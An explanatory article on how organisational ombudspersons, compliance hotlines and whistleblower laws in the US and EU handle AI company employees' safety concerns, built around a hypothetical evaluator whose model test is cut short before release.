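# Ombudspersons and protected internal reporting of AI safety concerns within companies

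## What are ombudspersons and protected internal reporting channels?

An organisational ombudsperson works inside an organisation but outside its chain of management, hearing concerns in confidence and helping to resolve them informally, without power to decide or punish. The word is Swedish for "representative", according to the commentary in the American Bar Association's *Resolution 503* (2026), and universities, hospitals, corporations and charities all employ ombudspersons. The office is one kind of internal reporting channel, which is any route a company provides for raising concerns internally. Hotlines, compliance teams and board committees are others. A channel is "protected" when something stops the company from punishing the people who use it. Since 2024, employees of AI companies have been asking for protected channels because they may learn of a danger in a new model before anyone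 outside does.

Suppose an evaluator works at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Her small team tests each new model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to plan a cyberattack. Shortly before a release, her managers end one of these tests early, and she believes they cut the part that mattered. She may be wrong, since the managers may have seen enough or known of another test that checked for the same capability, but she cannot find out alone.

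Her complaint also bears on whether the company followed its own safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing for and limiting severe risks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In July 2024, OpenAI's framework ruled out releasing any new model that crossed a "medium" risk threshold, according to ZDNET's *OpenAI shares safety updates after whistleblower complaints, lawmaker demands*. If testing stops halfway, a model that exceeds such a threshold can be rated below it.

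An employee worried about a stopped safety test could tell her manager, who might restart it the same afternoon but may also be the person who stopped it. She could use the compliance hotline, a phone line or web form for formal reports, whose staff open a file and can start an investigation. An ombudsperson, if the company has one, would discuss her options with her and might raise the concern with senior managers without naming her, but could not restart the test or order anyone else to. A board committee has authority over the managers and can delay the release.

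Telling a regulator, a legislator or a journalist about a safety concern is external disclosure. A regulator can demand documents and impose penalties where a law gives it that power. A journalist can publish the story but can't compel anyone to act, and an employee who goes to one probably breaches the confidentiality terms in her contract. Before choosing a route, she will want to know who learns her name and whether anyone then has to act on her concern.

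### The four principles of the organisational ombudsperson

The International Ombuds Association, a professional body, builds its standards on four principles, which it listed in its *Comparison Table for IOA Standards of Practice* (2022). The fuller wording in force at the start of 2026, which the association printed beside its proposed changes in *IOA Standards of Practice Revisions For Community January 2026* (2026), comes to this:

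- Independence: the ombudsperson reports to the highest authority possible in the organisation, holds no other post that compromises the role, chooses the office's staff, runs its budget, and alone decides whether and how to take up a concern.
- Impartiality: the ombudsperson has no personal stake in the outcome and argues for fair procedure, never on behalf of one person.
- Informality: the ombudsperson makes no business decisions, judges no disputes, conducts no formal investigations and takes no part in disciplinary or grievance proceedings. Nobody has to use the office.
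- Confidentiality: the ombudsperson does not reveal who came or what they said, and keeps no permanent records of it. Exceptions cover an imminent risk of serious harm, the visitor's own permission, the ombudsperson's defence against a complaint of misconduct, and cases where a court or regulator finds strong enough grounds to require disclosure.

In *Clarifications to the IOA SOPs and Code of Ethics* (2026), the association describes the current revision as a clarification. Its January proposals keep all four principles.

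Rowe and MacAllister (2025), in *The Unique—and Effective—Quartet of Standards of Practice of Organizational Ombuds*, argue that the four principles only work together. An ombudsperson who kept formal case files would face constant requests for them and could not keep a visitor's confidence. One who made decisions for management would sometimes have to favour one employee over another, and would lose their standing as a neutral party. One who reported to the compliance office would have to keep the records that formal proceedings require, and so could not keep confidences either. Rowe and MacAllister expect the role to collapse if an employer adopts only some of the principles. They reason from how the parts of the job fit together and do not compare offices that follow all four principles with offices that follow only some.

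This design has a drawback for the evaluator, because even telling the ombudsperson everything does not put the company on notice. A company is on notice when the law treats it as knowing of a problem, so that it may have to act. As Rowe and MacAllister explain, the idea comes from agency law, the rules on when one person acts for another. If an employee reports to someone who has both the authority and the direct responsibility to respond, a court may hold that the company knew, but a properly constituted ombudsperson has neither. If the evaluator wants the company to be answerable for what she knows, she has to take the concern somewhere else as well, and the ombudsperson can tell her where.

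In February 2026, the American Bar Association adopted a model statute containing the same rule, which it urges every state to pass. Under the model statute, an ombudsperson receives notice only where another law expressly requires it. The model has no legal force until a state enacts it.

### Other offices with the same title

An investigating ombudsperson takes formal complaints, investigates them and recommends remedies. Most public-sector ombudsmen follow this older model, known to specialists as "classical", and handle citizens' grievances against public bodies. Their international association has more than 200 member programmes in 100 countries, according to the Ombuds Blog (2026). An investigating ombudsperson may open a case without taking sides but, as Rowe and MacAllister point out, often ends it by concluding that somebody was wrong and pressing for a particular outcome. Unlike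 an organisational ombudsperson, such an office could ask for the test logs in the evaluator's case and the messages in which her managers decided to stop, and then publish or circulate a finding.

Some corporations add to the confusion by calling a compliance officer an "ombudsman". Rowe and MacAllister note that these officers have formal duties, including serving as an official reporting channel, and that their employers do not designate them as independent, impartial or almost wholly confidential. An evaluator therefore learns little from the title and needs to ask whether the person who holds it takes formal reports.

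Unlike an ombudsperson, a compliance hotline takes formal reports. Its staff act for the company, so a report to them can put the company on notice, and they or their colleagues may then investigate. The American Bar Association considers it "nearly impossible" for a compliance officer to be independent enough to also serve as an ombudsperson, because of the officer's formal duties. A company can run both offices, and the ombudsperson can refer visitors who want a formal record to the hotline.

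### Confidential, anonymous, protected

The recipient of a confidential report knows who made it and promises not to reveal their identity, while the recipient of an anonymous report does not know who made it. If the evaluator reports confidentially to an ombudsperson, she can explain the technical detail and answer questions, but her safety depends on the ombudsperson keeping her identity secret. If she instead submits a web form without her name, the recipient has no name to reveal but cannot easily ask her to clarify. The content of the report may still identify her, since only a few people knew how long the test should have run.

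An employee can combine confidentiality with anonymity. An ombudsperson who knows her identity can help her write a detailed anonymous letter to the executive in charge of a release. Rowe and MacAllister mention this as one of several options.

Secrecy and anonymity don't determine what happens to an employee if the company finds out that she raised a concern. Retaliation is harm done to her for raising it, ranging from dismissal to being left out of meetings. "Protected" can mean several things here, which differ in what she can do if the company retaliates.

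The weakest form of protection is a company's promise not to retaliate. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, its research leaders said the company does not dismiss employees for raising concerns, as reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI attributed the dismissals to mishandling of sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three dispute this and that one of them called the stated reason a pretext. Outsiders cannot tell from the public statements who is right. Even when a company keeps such a promise, an employee may believe it was broken, and a promise alone provides nobody independent to decide between them.

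A contract term is firmer because an employee can sue to enforce it. The American Bar Association also lists express or implied contract as one basis for ombuds confidentiality, along with state shield laws, a federal statute and a privilege that some courts recognise. But companies draft most employment contracts and can write them to silence employees rather than protect them.

A statute binds the company regardless of what it has promised or drafted. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert group's study requested by California's governor, defines whistleblower protections as legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation against people who report wrongdoing in an organisation. It adds that existing laws tend to apply only if the subject of the report qualifies and the employee has followed the established procedure. The evaluator can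 follow the procedure, but it is much less clear whether a shortened test is a qualifying subject.

### Why AI makes the question sharper

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue that reports from staff matter more in AI than in most industries, because often only the people who helped to build a model can recognise its risks, and because in 2025 the United States mostly did not require outside audits, pre-release testing or incident reports. Even in securities trading, which has been closely regulated for decades, the authorities rely on insiders. The Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, writes that for now the public learns only what AI companies choose to release about safety incidents.

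For example, the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed say they had raised concerns inside the company about possible new model designs that could speed up capability gains while making the systems harder to understand or control, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Those designs are among the company's most closely guarded secrets, so an outside safety expert probably could not have raised the same concerns.

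The other reason is that a dangerous decision may break no law. Bullock and Arnold work through a case close to the evaluator's. In a routine safety test, a company finds that its new model, with a little manipulation, can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get round, releases the model and misdescribes the test results in public. A prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but before one it is at best highly uncertain that the company has done anything illegal. An employee who reported the decision could not count on protection from a law that covers only reports of illegality. When Bullock and Arnold wrote, in mid-2025, the most important protection for staff of frontier developers was a California statute with that limit.

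California has since passed a law on frontier developers that includes whistleblower provisions. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect reports of substantial and specific dangers even if no law was broken, but it was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

One argument for keeping such protection narrow is that too broad a law could let a disgruntled employee give technical secrets to a competitor. Bullock and Arnold, who favour the bill, accept this and approve of its limits. It protects reports of danger made within the company or to government officials, but not to the press. The quality of the internal channel therefore matters more, since it is one of the few places where an employee may speak about confidential work.

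### The demand of 2024

The present debate began in May 2024, when news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad non-disparagement and non-disclosure terms, and that those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold write that the terms would have indefinitely barred former staff from criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of facts already public. OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

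OpenAI apologised quickly and promised not to enforce the terms, and by July it had removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process, as ZDNET reported. But the law had not changed. Bullock and Arnold observe that any frontier developer could still propose similar restrictions, and that the threat of a lawsuit can keep people quiet even if the company would lose in court.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They complained that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address them. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo explained in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn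 of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024) that they feared retaliation. The group is too small to show how common that fear was among their colleagues.

The signatories made four requests of AI companies:

1. Make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risk, and do not take away vested equity or other earned benefits in response to such criticism.
2. Provide a "verifiably anonymous" process through which current and former employees can raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
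3. Support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Hilton and colleagues accept that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it before going public. Until then, they hold, employees should stay free to go to the public. The evaluator's right to call a journalist would therefore depend on whether her company had built such a process. The signatories did not describe a mechanism, though "verifiably" suggests that an employee should be able to check the anonymity herself rather than trust the company.

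OpenAI replied by pointing to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and the company's safety leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. These meet at most part of the request, because the signatories wanted concerns to reach regulators and an independent body as well as the board. They had also written that they did not trust a company's own governance to provide effective oversight. More than two years later, in October 2026, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking him to protect the company's whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

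## What happens to a concern taken to an ombudsperson?

A concern taken to an ombudsperson starts as a private conversation and may go no further. Except in emergencies, it goes further only if the visitor (the profession's word for someone who uses the office) agrees, or if the ombudsperson can pass it on without revealing who the visitor is. The hotline and the board committee that OpenAI pointed to in 2024 are not ombudsperson's offices.

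The International Ombuds Association (IOA) sets out the profession's working rules in its Standards of Practice, which it last overhauled in 2022. The standards are based on a Code of Ethics from the same year, which lists the profession's core values and the four principles, according to IOA's *Summary of Changes* (2022). In June 2026, IOA sent its members a final draft of revised standards, according to Ombuds Blog's *IOA Seeks Feedback on Final Draft of Standards of Practice* (2026). Comments closed on 16 July, and the board was then to consider adopting the draft.

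### From first contact to a report of trends

A careful ombudsperson explains the terms before hearing the concern: the conversation is off the record, using the office is voluntary, telling the ombudsperson does not count as telling the company, and confidentiality has limits. The American Bar Association recommends this opening statement partly because a visitor who hears the terms and carries on has arguably entered an implied contract, which may help to keep the conversation out of court later. Under a clause that the International Ombuds Association added in 2022, using the office also means agreeing not to call the ombudsperson as a witness.

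The exception for an imminent risk of serious harm leaves much to the ombudsperson's judgment. The standards don't define "imminent" or "serious", and they permit disclosure but don't require it. Before 2022, they also required that the ombudsperson have no other reasonable option, but the current text omits this condition. Usually there is another option, such as seeking advice without naming anyone, or getting the information to somebody who can act on it while keeping its source confidential.

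Once the terms are clear, the ombudsperson helps the visitor separate what she saw from what she suspects and work out what she wants to happen. IOA's *Compendium Document* (2026), a draft guide to the revised standards, describes three paths. The visitor can act herself, for instance by speaking to her supervisor. The ombudsperson can step in on her behalf, perhaps by putting a hypothetical question to the audit office. Or she can file a formal report elsewhere. The paths can overlap, and the ombudsperson's job is to help her choose.

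If the employee decides to act herself, the ombudsperson coaches her. They plan what to ask, which evidence to bring and what to do if the answer is no. If she would rather he stepped in, he can mediate in person if both she and the other person consent. If they do not want to meet, he can carry messages between them, which practitioners call shuttle diplomacy. He may take a specific step on her behalf only with her express permission, unless he can do it without revealing who she is, and he may decline even with permission. If she wants to make a formal report, he tells her which office accepts them.

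He can also report trends to the company's leaders without naming anyone, and recommend changes in general terms. Suppose three evaluators from different teams tell him, over a few months, that managers ended their tests early before a launch. He can then tell the chief executive that test plans are changing late and without written reasons, a pattern none of the evaluators could have known about alone. If only one evaluator had come to him, he would have to be more careful, because reporting her case as a trend would identify her.

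### Charter, records and notice

An ombudsperson can keep these promises only if the company has agreed to them in advance. The International Ombuds Association therefore requires each office to have a charter, or a similar document, approved by executive leadership. The charter should cover the reporting line and the ombudsperson's control of the budget and staff.

The reporting line matters because some companies place the ombuds office under their compliance department. When the International Ombuds Association (IOA) revised its standards in 2022, its drafters cited growing evidence of this practice and warned that it made it harder for the profession to claim that telling an ombudsperson does not formally notify the organisation. The IOA's *Revised SOP Considerations Community Discussions* nevertheless advises that an ombudsperson with access to the top of the organisation may be funded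 by, or report to, another part of it without necessarily breaking the standards.

The American Bar Association's model statute calls for the ombudsperson to have separate legal counsel where their interests and the company's diverge. The statute's commentary says the office needs its own money in case it and the company end up on opposite sides of a lawsuit.

The ombudsperson's own job has much less protection. Neither the 2022 standards nor the model statute sets a term of office or limits the company's power to dismiss the ombudsperson. Ombuds Blog reports that the June 2026 draft would bar companies from retaliating against ombudspersons or their visitors. A company could add further protections to the charter, such as a fixed term that only the board may end early. An AI company probably should do so if its ombudsperson may have to deliver bad news about a launch.

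Nobody outside the company enforces any of this. The American Bar Association acknowledges in its report on its model statute that the profession can censure a certified ombudsperson or revoke the certificate, but that anyone can use the title without one.

The office keeps few records because somebody may later demand anything it keeps. It destroys even its working notes on a regular schedule. Since 2022 the company has shared the duty to keep that information secure, because an ombudsperson who uses the company's email and calendar cannot secure them alone.

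Refusing to accept notice on the company's behalf also protects confidentiality. If telling the ombudsperson counted as telling the company, the company would be answerable for facts that none of its managers had heard, and its lawyers would want the ombudsperson to share them. The International Ombuds Association also intended the refusal to keep ombudspersons from falling under the reporting requirements of American federal agencies, such as the Department of Education and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

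The rule protects the employer as well. The American Bar Association lists as a benefit of its model statute that organisations and their leaders could be confident they would not be liable for communications with the ombudsperson. An employee who wants her company held responsible for a danger has the opposite interest. If the ombudsperson passes her concern to an executive with authority over the release, a court might treat the company as knowing of it, but she would have no document to prove that the executive was told.

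Some courts may also reject the rule. The American Bar Association warns that, because an ombudsperson is often a senior employee, a court could find that he is the company's agent and has the same disclosure duties as its other employees.

### A release due in a week

Suppose that the evaluator's company has an office of this kind and plans to release the model next Monday.

On Monday she calls from her own phone, and the ombudsperson sees her that afternoon. She tells him that her managers stopped the three-stage test after the second stage and that nobody told the team why. She doesn't know whether another team had already covered the third. He asks who could still delay the release and how late they could do it. She doesn't know that either, so he suggests that she find out first.

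On Tuesday the ombudsperson and the employee rehearse her conversation with her manager. The ombudsperson advises her to ask why the third stage was unnecessary, without accusing anyone. If her manager can show her another team's results, the matter may be settled by lunchtime, with no complaint on anyone's file. An informal conversation works well in that case because she was missing information, and a formal investigation would have taken longer to provide it. But her manager may tell her that the decision was made by someone above him.

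On Wednesday, with her permission, the ombudsperson asks the executive who signs off on the release a hypothetical question: how would a test that ended early be treated in the sign-off? So few people ran the test that the executive may guess who raised the concern. Under the standards, the ombudsperson has access to the people and information he needs for his informal role, but he cannot compel an answer, and he probably lacks the technical knowledge to judge one.

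By Thursday the executive has replied. Perhaps nobody can produce a written reason for stopping, and the executive orders the third stage to run over the weekend. Or the executive says that the launch date stands and the company will repeat the test afterwards. In that case mediation can do little, because managers have understood the risk and accepted it, and the ombudsperson has no vote on the decision.

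On Friday the evaluator files a written report with the board's safety committee. This puts the company on notice, but the committee has only a weekend to read the report, find an engineer who can explain it and reach a decision. If she had filed on Monday, it would have had a week. The standards did not require her to wait, because a company that follows them cannot make a visit to the ombudsperson a required step in a formal process. With a deadline this close, she would do better to file at once and use the ombudsperson for advice on wording the report and dealing with her managers afterwards.

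Ombudspersons could reasonably disagree about whether to warn the board without the evaluator's permission. The release is imminent, but the harm depends on whether the model has the dangerous capability, whether its safeguards fail and whether somebody misuses it. The American Bar Association's commentary illustrates a related exception with a visitor who later became violent, and imminent harm is a much easier test to apply to a person like that than to software. The evaluator should ask the ombudsperson on Monday how he interprets the imminent-harm clause.

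An investigating ombudsperson would have taken a formal complaint on Monday, then collected the records and interviewed her managers. The ombudsperson would have to tell the managers enough about the complaint for them to answer it, so her name would be harder to protect. The investigation would be unlikely to finish within a week, although the ombudsperson could recommend early that the company hold the release.

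The company could refuse to act on the concern. Government ombudsmen, the older model, get their power from statute and publicity. In 1969 the American Bar Association urged state and local governments to consider appointing ombudsmen who could inquire into all administrative actions and criticise them in public. An AI company that created such an office would decide how freely it could investigate and criticise the company.

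### Can a court make an ombudsperson testify?

If the company later dismisses the evaluator and she sues, either side may want to know what the ombudsperson heard. He can refuse to testify if the court recognises a privilege, a legal right to withhold evidence. Federal Rule of Evidence 501 lets federal courts decide whether to recognise new privileges in the light of "reason and experience". In two lawsuits against the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, courts reached opposite decisions on whether to recognise one, although both cases concerned the same company ombudsman, Therese Clemente.

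In *Kientzy v. McDonnell Douglas*, the company had dismissed Mary Kientzy, a security officer, in August 1988 after a disciplinary committee ruled against her. She went to Clemente, but the company dismissed her anyway. She sued for sex discrimination and wanted to question Clemente about what staff had told her, including a committee member who had since died. Magistrate Judge David Noce, in *Memorandum and Order* (1991), ruled that she could not. He applied a four-part test that courts use for new privileges:

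1. The person speaking believed that the communication would stay secret.
2. Secrecy is essential to the relationship.
3. Society considers the relationship worth fostering.
4. Disclosure would harm the relationship more than it would help to decide the lawsuit correctly.

Noce found that Clemente's office met all four conditions. The head of the office was a vice-president outside the personnel department, with direct access to the company's president, and the office had refused to let the company see its files on Kientzy. Despite the privilege, Noce allowed Kientzy to ask other witnesses about facts they knew, including facts they had passed to Clemente, as long as she did not ask what they had said to Clemente.

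Frank Carman lost his job at McDonnell Douglas in a round of layoffs in October 1992. He sued for age discrimination and asked for Clemente's notes on him and on the layoffs. The trial court denied the request, citing the privilege, but the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit reversed. In *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1997), Chief Judge Richard Arnold held that the company had not met the heavy burden of justifying a new privilege. It had offered no evidence that ombudsmen settle disputes better than other informal methods. It had also failed to show that the office's benefits would mostly disappear without the privilege, since an ombudsman could still promise to keep what employees said from management.

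Arnold doubted that fear of a lawsuit keeps employees away. He thought they worry more that the ombudsman sides with the company and will repeat everything to management, and that a privilege would not ease that worry. He also reasoned that an employee with a good complaint generally has nothing to hide. Neither judge had data on what employees fear. Arnold's reasoning fits a complaint about a layoff better than the evaluator's, because she may have described an unreleased model and named colleagues who agreed with her.

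In both cases the company argued for secrecy, and the employee, who had lost a job, wanted disclosure. Confidentiality can therefore work against a former visitor, as it did against Kientzy. The evaluator could find that the ombudsperson, the only person who knows how early she raised her concern, has no notes and will resist giving evidence.

The *Carman* ruling binds federal trial courts in the Eighth Circuit, which includes Missouri, where both cases began, but not California. Elsewhere, an ombudsperson can still ask a court to recognize the privilege, but the American Bar Association calls this challenging because some states have no equivalent of Rule 501 and the ombudsperson must persuade the court on the facts of each case. State mediation laws help only in part. The bar association counts fourteen states that have adopted the Uniform Mediation Act, and much of what an ombudsperson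 hears is unrelated to mediation.

The profession's 2009 standards described conversations with an ombudsperson as privileged. The International Ombuds Association dropped that wording in 2022 because its drafters thought that claiming a right without legal backing made the other standards less credible. An ombudsperson must still oppose disclosing these conversations, but the standards now allow for cases where a court or regulator overrules the objection.

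The American Bar Association's model statute would bar courts from compelling disclosure, except in the cases it lists. The association's ombuds committee turned to state legislatures in March 2026, according to Ombuds Blog's *ABA Ombuds Committee Signals Pivot to State Legislative Strategy* (2026), and IOA (2026) has since announced a joint taskforce to plan the lobbying. IOA says ombudspersons increasingly face requests to reveal confidential information in litigation. For now, a visitor should assume that a court may order the ombudsperson to reveal what they discussed.

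### Objections to the office

Arnold's point about bias is a problem whatever the law of evidence, because the company pays the ombudsperson and can usually dismiss them. Practitioners reply that the reporting line, separate budget and charter keep the ombudsperson independent in practice, and they can point to Clemente's office, which refused to hand over its files on Kientzy. But McDonnell Douglas accepted that refusal and then supported the office in court, where secrecy suited the company's defence. The case would be stronger evidence of independence if the office had withheld a file that the company badly needed.

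The lack of power is harder to answer. Noce recorded that the McDonnell Douglas office had received about 4,800 communications since it opened in 1985. According to Noce, Kientzy did not dispute that the office had no authority to overturn a disciplinary committee's decision and had never succeeded in getting one reversed. These figures don't give a success rate, because the ruling has no breakdown of who contacted the office or why, and Arnold later complained that nobody had given the courts any context for the total. An ombudsperson may also be more effective before managers make a formal decision than afterwards, but the evaluator's managers have already made theirs.

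The profession's reply, which follows from Rowe and MacAllister's case for the four principles, is that an ombudsperson with power would lose the neutrality that brings visitors in. That is a good reason to keep the office informal, but also a reason for a company not to rely on it alone for safety disputes. BP, Boeing and NASA have appointed ombudspersons, and their experience is a better guide to what such offices can do about technical danger than a dispute over a dismissal.

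Critics can also object that complaints may go no further than the ombuds office. An employee who has told a sympathetic ombudsperson about a danger may feel that she has reported it, even though the company has no record of it and no duty to act. Practitioners answer that using the office is voluntary, that ombudspersons refer visitors to formal channels, and that they warn leaders about patterns in the concerns they hear. The first two answers depend on the ombudsperson telling the employee plainly, at the first meeting, that she has not yet reported anything.

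An ombuds office that destroys its notes can publish the number of visitors and the subjects they raised, but nobody can trace those concerns to a restarted test or a delayed release. An AI company could partly address this by having the office publish each year how many safety concerns it heard, how many it referred to a formal channel, and how many visitors later said the problem had been fixed.

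## How does reporting inside a company differ in law from telling a regulator?

Whistleblower statutes generally protect an employee who reports wrongdoing to the government agency that oversees the matter. Fewer protect an employee who tells only her employer, and those that do usually specify whom in the company she must tell. An employee who follows her company's advice to use its internal channel can therefore have less legal protection than a colleague who went straight to a regulator.

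The statutes also differ in whom they cover, what the employee must believe, whether she must suspect a breach of the law, and what she can recover if the company punishes her. The general statutes apply to AI companies as they do to other employers, and newer laws written for AI developers add to them.

### American statutes on fraud

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 301 requires a listed company's audit committee to set up a procedure for employees to confidentially and anonymously raise concerns about accounting or auditing. A publicly traded frontier developer must have this procedure, but section 301 does not require the committee to accept a report about a shortened safety test.

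Section 806 of the same act prohibits retaliation against employees of listed companies and of some of their private contractors. It protects an employee who reasonably believes she is reporting mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a breach of a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule or another federal law against defrauding shareholders. She can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress, her supervisor, or anyone else at the company with authority to "investigate, discover, or terminate misconduct". If the company punishes her, she has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor and can win reinstatement, back pay and legal costs.

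If a listed company stops a safety test early but tells investors that it completed the test, the evaluator may reasonably believe that the company is misleading them. Her report would then have a better chance of qualifying for legal protection than if the company had only stopped the test early, which is not fraud in itself.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers whistleblowers more. An employee can sue directly in federal court, usually within six years, and can recover double her back pay. The SEC also pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. But the act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives the SEC information about a securities violation, so it doesn't protect an employee who reports only inside the company.

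Paul Somers lost his case because of that definition. He was a vice-president at Digital Realty Trust, which owns data centres, and he alleged that the company dismissed him soon after he told senior managers about suspected breaches of securities law. He had not told the SEC, and he had missed the 180-day deadline for filing a complaint under Sarbanes-Oxley. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he could not sue under Dodd-Frank. The SEC had issued a rule extending the protection to people who reported only inside their companies, but the court held that the wording of the act did not allow it.

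### California and the European Union

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state statute that Bullock and Arnold singled out, matters more to the evaluator. It applies to private companies as well as listed ones, and it covers breaches of any state or federal law, not only fraud. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe her information shows such a breach. She can tell a government agency, a person with authority over her, or another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. If the company retaliates, she can sue for lost pay, other damages and legal fees.

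This section of California law covered only reports to the government until 2014, when it began to protect internal reports too. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the state's supreme court held that a report counts even if the recipient already knew of the violation. That helps the evaluator, whose managers already know that they stopped the test.

To be protected, an AI company employee who reports a concern must reasonably believe that the company is breaking a law, though she need not be right. This is a difficult test to meet when a company ignores its own safety framework, because doing so breaks no statute unless another law obliges the company to follow the framework. Some American workers outside AI companies may report dangers even when no one has broken the law. Bullock and Arnold point out that federal employees may report "substantial and specific" dangers and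 railroad workers may report hazardous safety conditions.

In the European Union, Directive 2019/1937 instead requires companies with 50 or more workers to set up an internal reporting channel and appoint an impartial person or department to follow up reports. Member states had to write the directive into national law by December 2021. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months of the acknowledgement, tell the person who made it what action it has taken.

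A worker may skip this channel and report directly to a public authority. The directive requires governments to encourage internal reporting where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the worker sees no risk of retaliation, but it does not make internal reporting a condition of protection. The authority also has three months to respond, or six in justified cases.

The directive protects disclosure to the public much more narrowly. A worker is protected if she has already reported to an authority, directly or after reporting internally, and nobody took appropriate action in time. She is also protected if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation or achieve little, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence.

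The directive protects more people than the American statutes do. Besides employees, it covers self-employed contractors, trainees, job applicants, former staff and colleagues who help someone report. An outside specialist a developer hires to test a model would qualify, whereas California's section 1102.5 refers to employees. Once a worker shows that she reported and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for other, justified reasons. Her report must still concern a breach of EU law in one of the listed fields, such as product safety or network security. "Breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without violating its wording, which gives her slightly more scope to report than she would have in California.

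### Four routes for the evaluator

The table applies these general statutes to the evaluator's stopped test, assuming she works in California. The last row covers EU law.

| | Ombudsperson | Compliance hotline | Regulator | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom the law protects** | Uncertain | Employees; under Sarbanes-Oxley, staff of listed companies and some contractors | Employees; under Dodd-Frank, anyone who has reported to the SEC | Nobody, under these statutes |
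| **What she must believe** | That her information shows a breach, if the report counts at all | That her information shows a breach, on reasonable grounds | The same as for the hotline | Her belief makes no difference |
| **Whether a breach of law is needed** | A reasonably suspected one | A reasonably suspected one | A reasonably suspected one | Not relevant |
| **Whether the recipient qualifies** | Doubtful, because the office has no power to investigate or correct | Yes, if its staff can investigate | Yes, but only the SEC for Dodd-Frank | No |
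| **Remedy** | Damages, if a court accepts the report | Damages and legal fees; reinstatement and back pay under Sarbanes-Oxley | The same, or double back pay under Dodd-Frank | None under these statutes |
| **In the EU** | Protected if the company has made the office its reporting channel | Protected, with feedback due within three months | Protected, with no need to report inside first | Protected only in an emergency or after other routes fail |

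Legal protection for reports to an ombudsperson is uncertain because of the features that define the office. Sarbanes-Oxley and the California statute both require the internal recipient to be the employee's superior or to have some authority over the problem. A company could argue that an organisational ombudsperson meets neither condition, so a visit to the office was not a protected report. The employee could reply that the statutes also mention authority to "discover" wrongdoing. She has a second argument under California law, which prohibits retaliation against an employee who the company believes may disclose something later. In the EU, a company can make an ombudsperson its official channel, but that person would then take formal reports and have to respond to the worker, as an investigating ombudsperson does.

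Confidentiality also makes retaliation harder to prove. A company cannot punish an employee for a report it does not know she made, so confidentiality may protect her better than any statute. But if the company guesses that she made the report and retaliates, she has to show that it knew. In *Boyd v. ITI Movats*, a 1994 case in the Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest*, a worker's claim failed partly because nothing showed that the employer knew of his concerns when it chose him for a layoff.

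Two auditors at Boeing told a Seattle newspaper about what they saw as weaknesses in the company's auditing, and Boeing fired them. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, held that Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect leaks to the media, because the act lists the people who may receive a report and journalists are not among them.

### The nuclear precedent

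Nuclear workers in the United States once lost cases because they had told only their employers about safety problems. The first was Charles Atchison, who inspected welds for the contractor Brown & Root at Comanche Peak, a nuclear plant near Glen Rose, Texas. He had to report any work he found that did not meet specifications. In March 1982 he reported defective welds near the ones he was assigned to inspect. A superior complained that he was going beyond his job, although a later inspection confirmed some of the defects. Brown & Root dismissed him in April, after two more disputed reports, because, in the words of a memorandum, "he refuses to limit his scope of responsibility."

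Atchison complained to the Department of Labor under the Energy Reorganization Act, the statute that governs the nuclear regulator. The department's judge found that he had lied on his job application and falsified documents, but also that he had filed his reports in good faith and that Brown & Root had dismissed him for filing them. The Secretary of Labor upheld her decision but did not reinstate him.

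The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, set the Secretary's order aside in *Brown & Root, Inc. v. Donovan* (1984). The statute protected employees who took part in official proceedings or "in any other action to carry out the purposes" of nuclear law. The Secretary had read "action" as any conduct, but Judge E. Grady Jolly read it as something resembling a proceeding because it came at the end of a list of proceedings. He also pointed to the mine safety statute, which Congress had amended only a year before it passed the nuclear provision. That statute expressly protected miners who complained to the mine's operator, but the nuclear provision had no such wording. Jolly concluded that an employee had no protection without some contact with "a competent organ of government".

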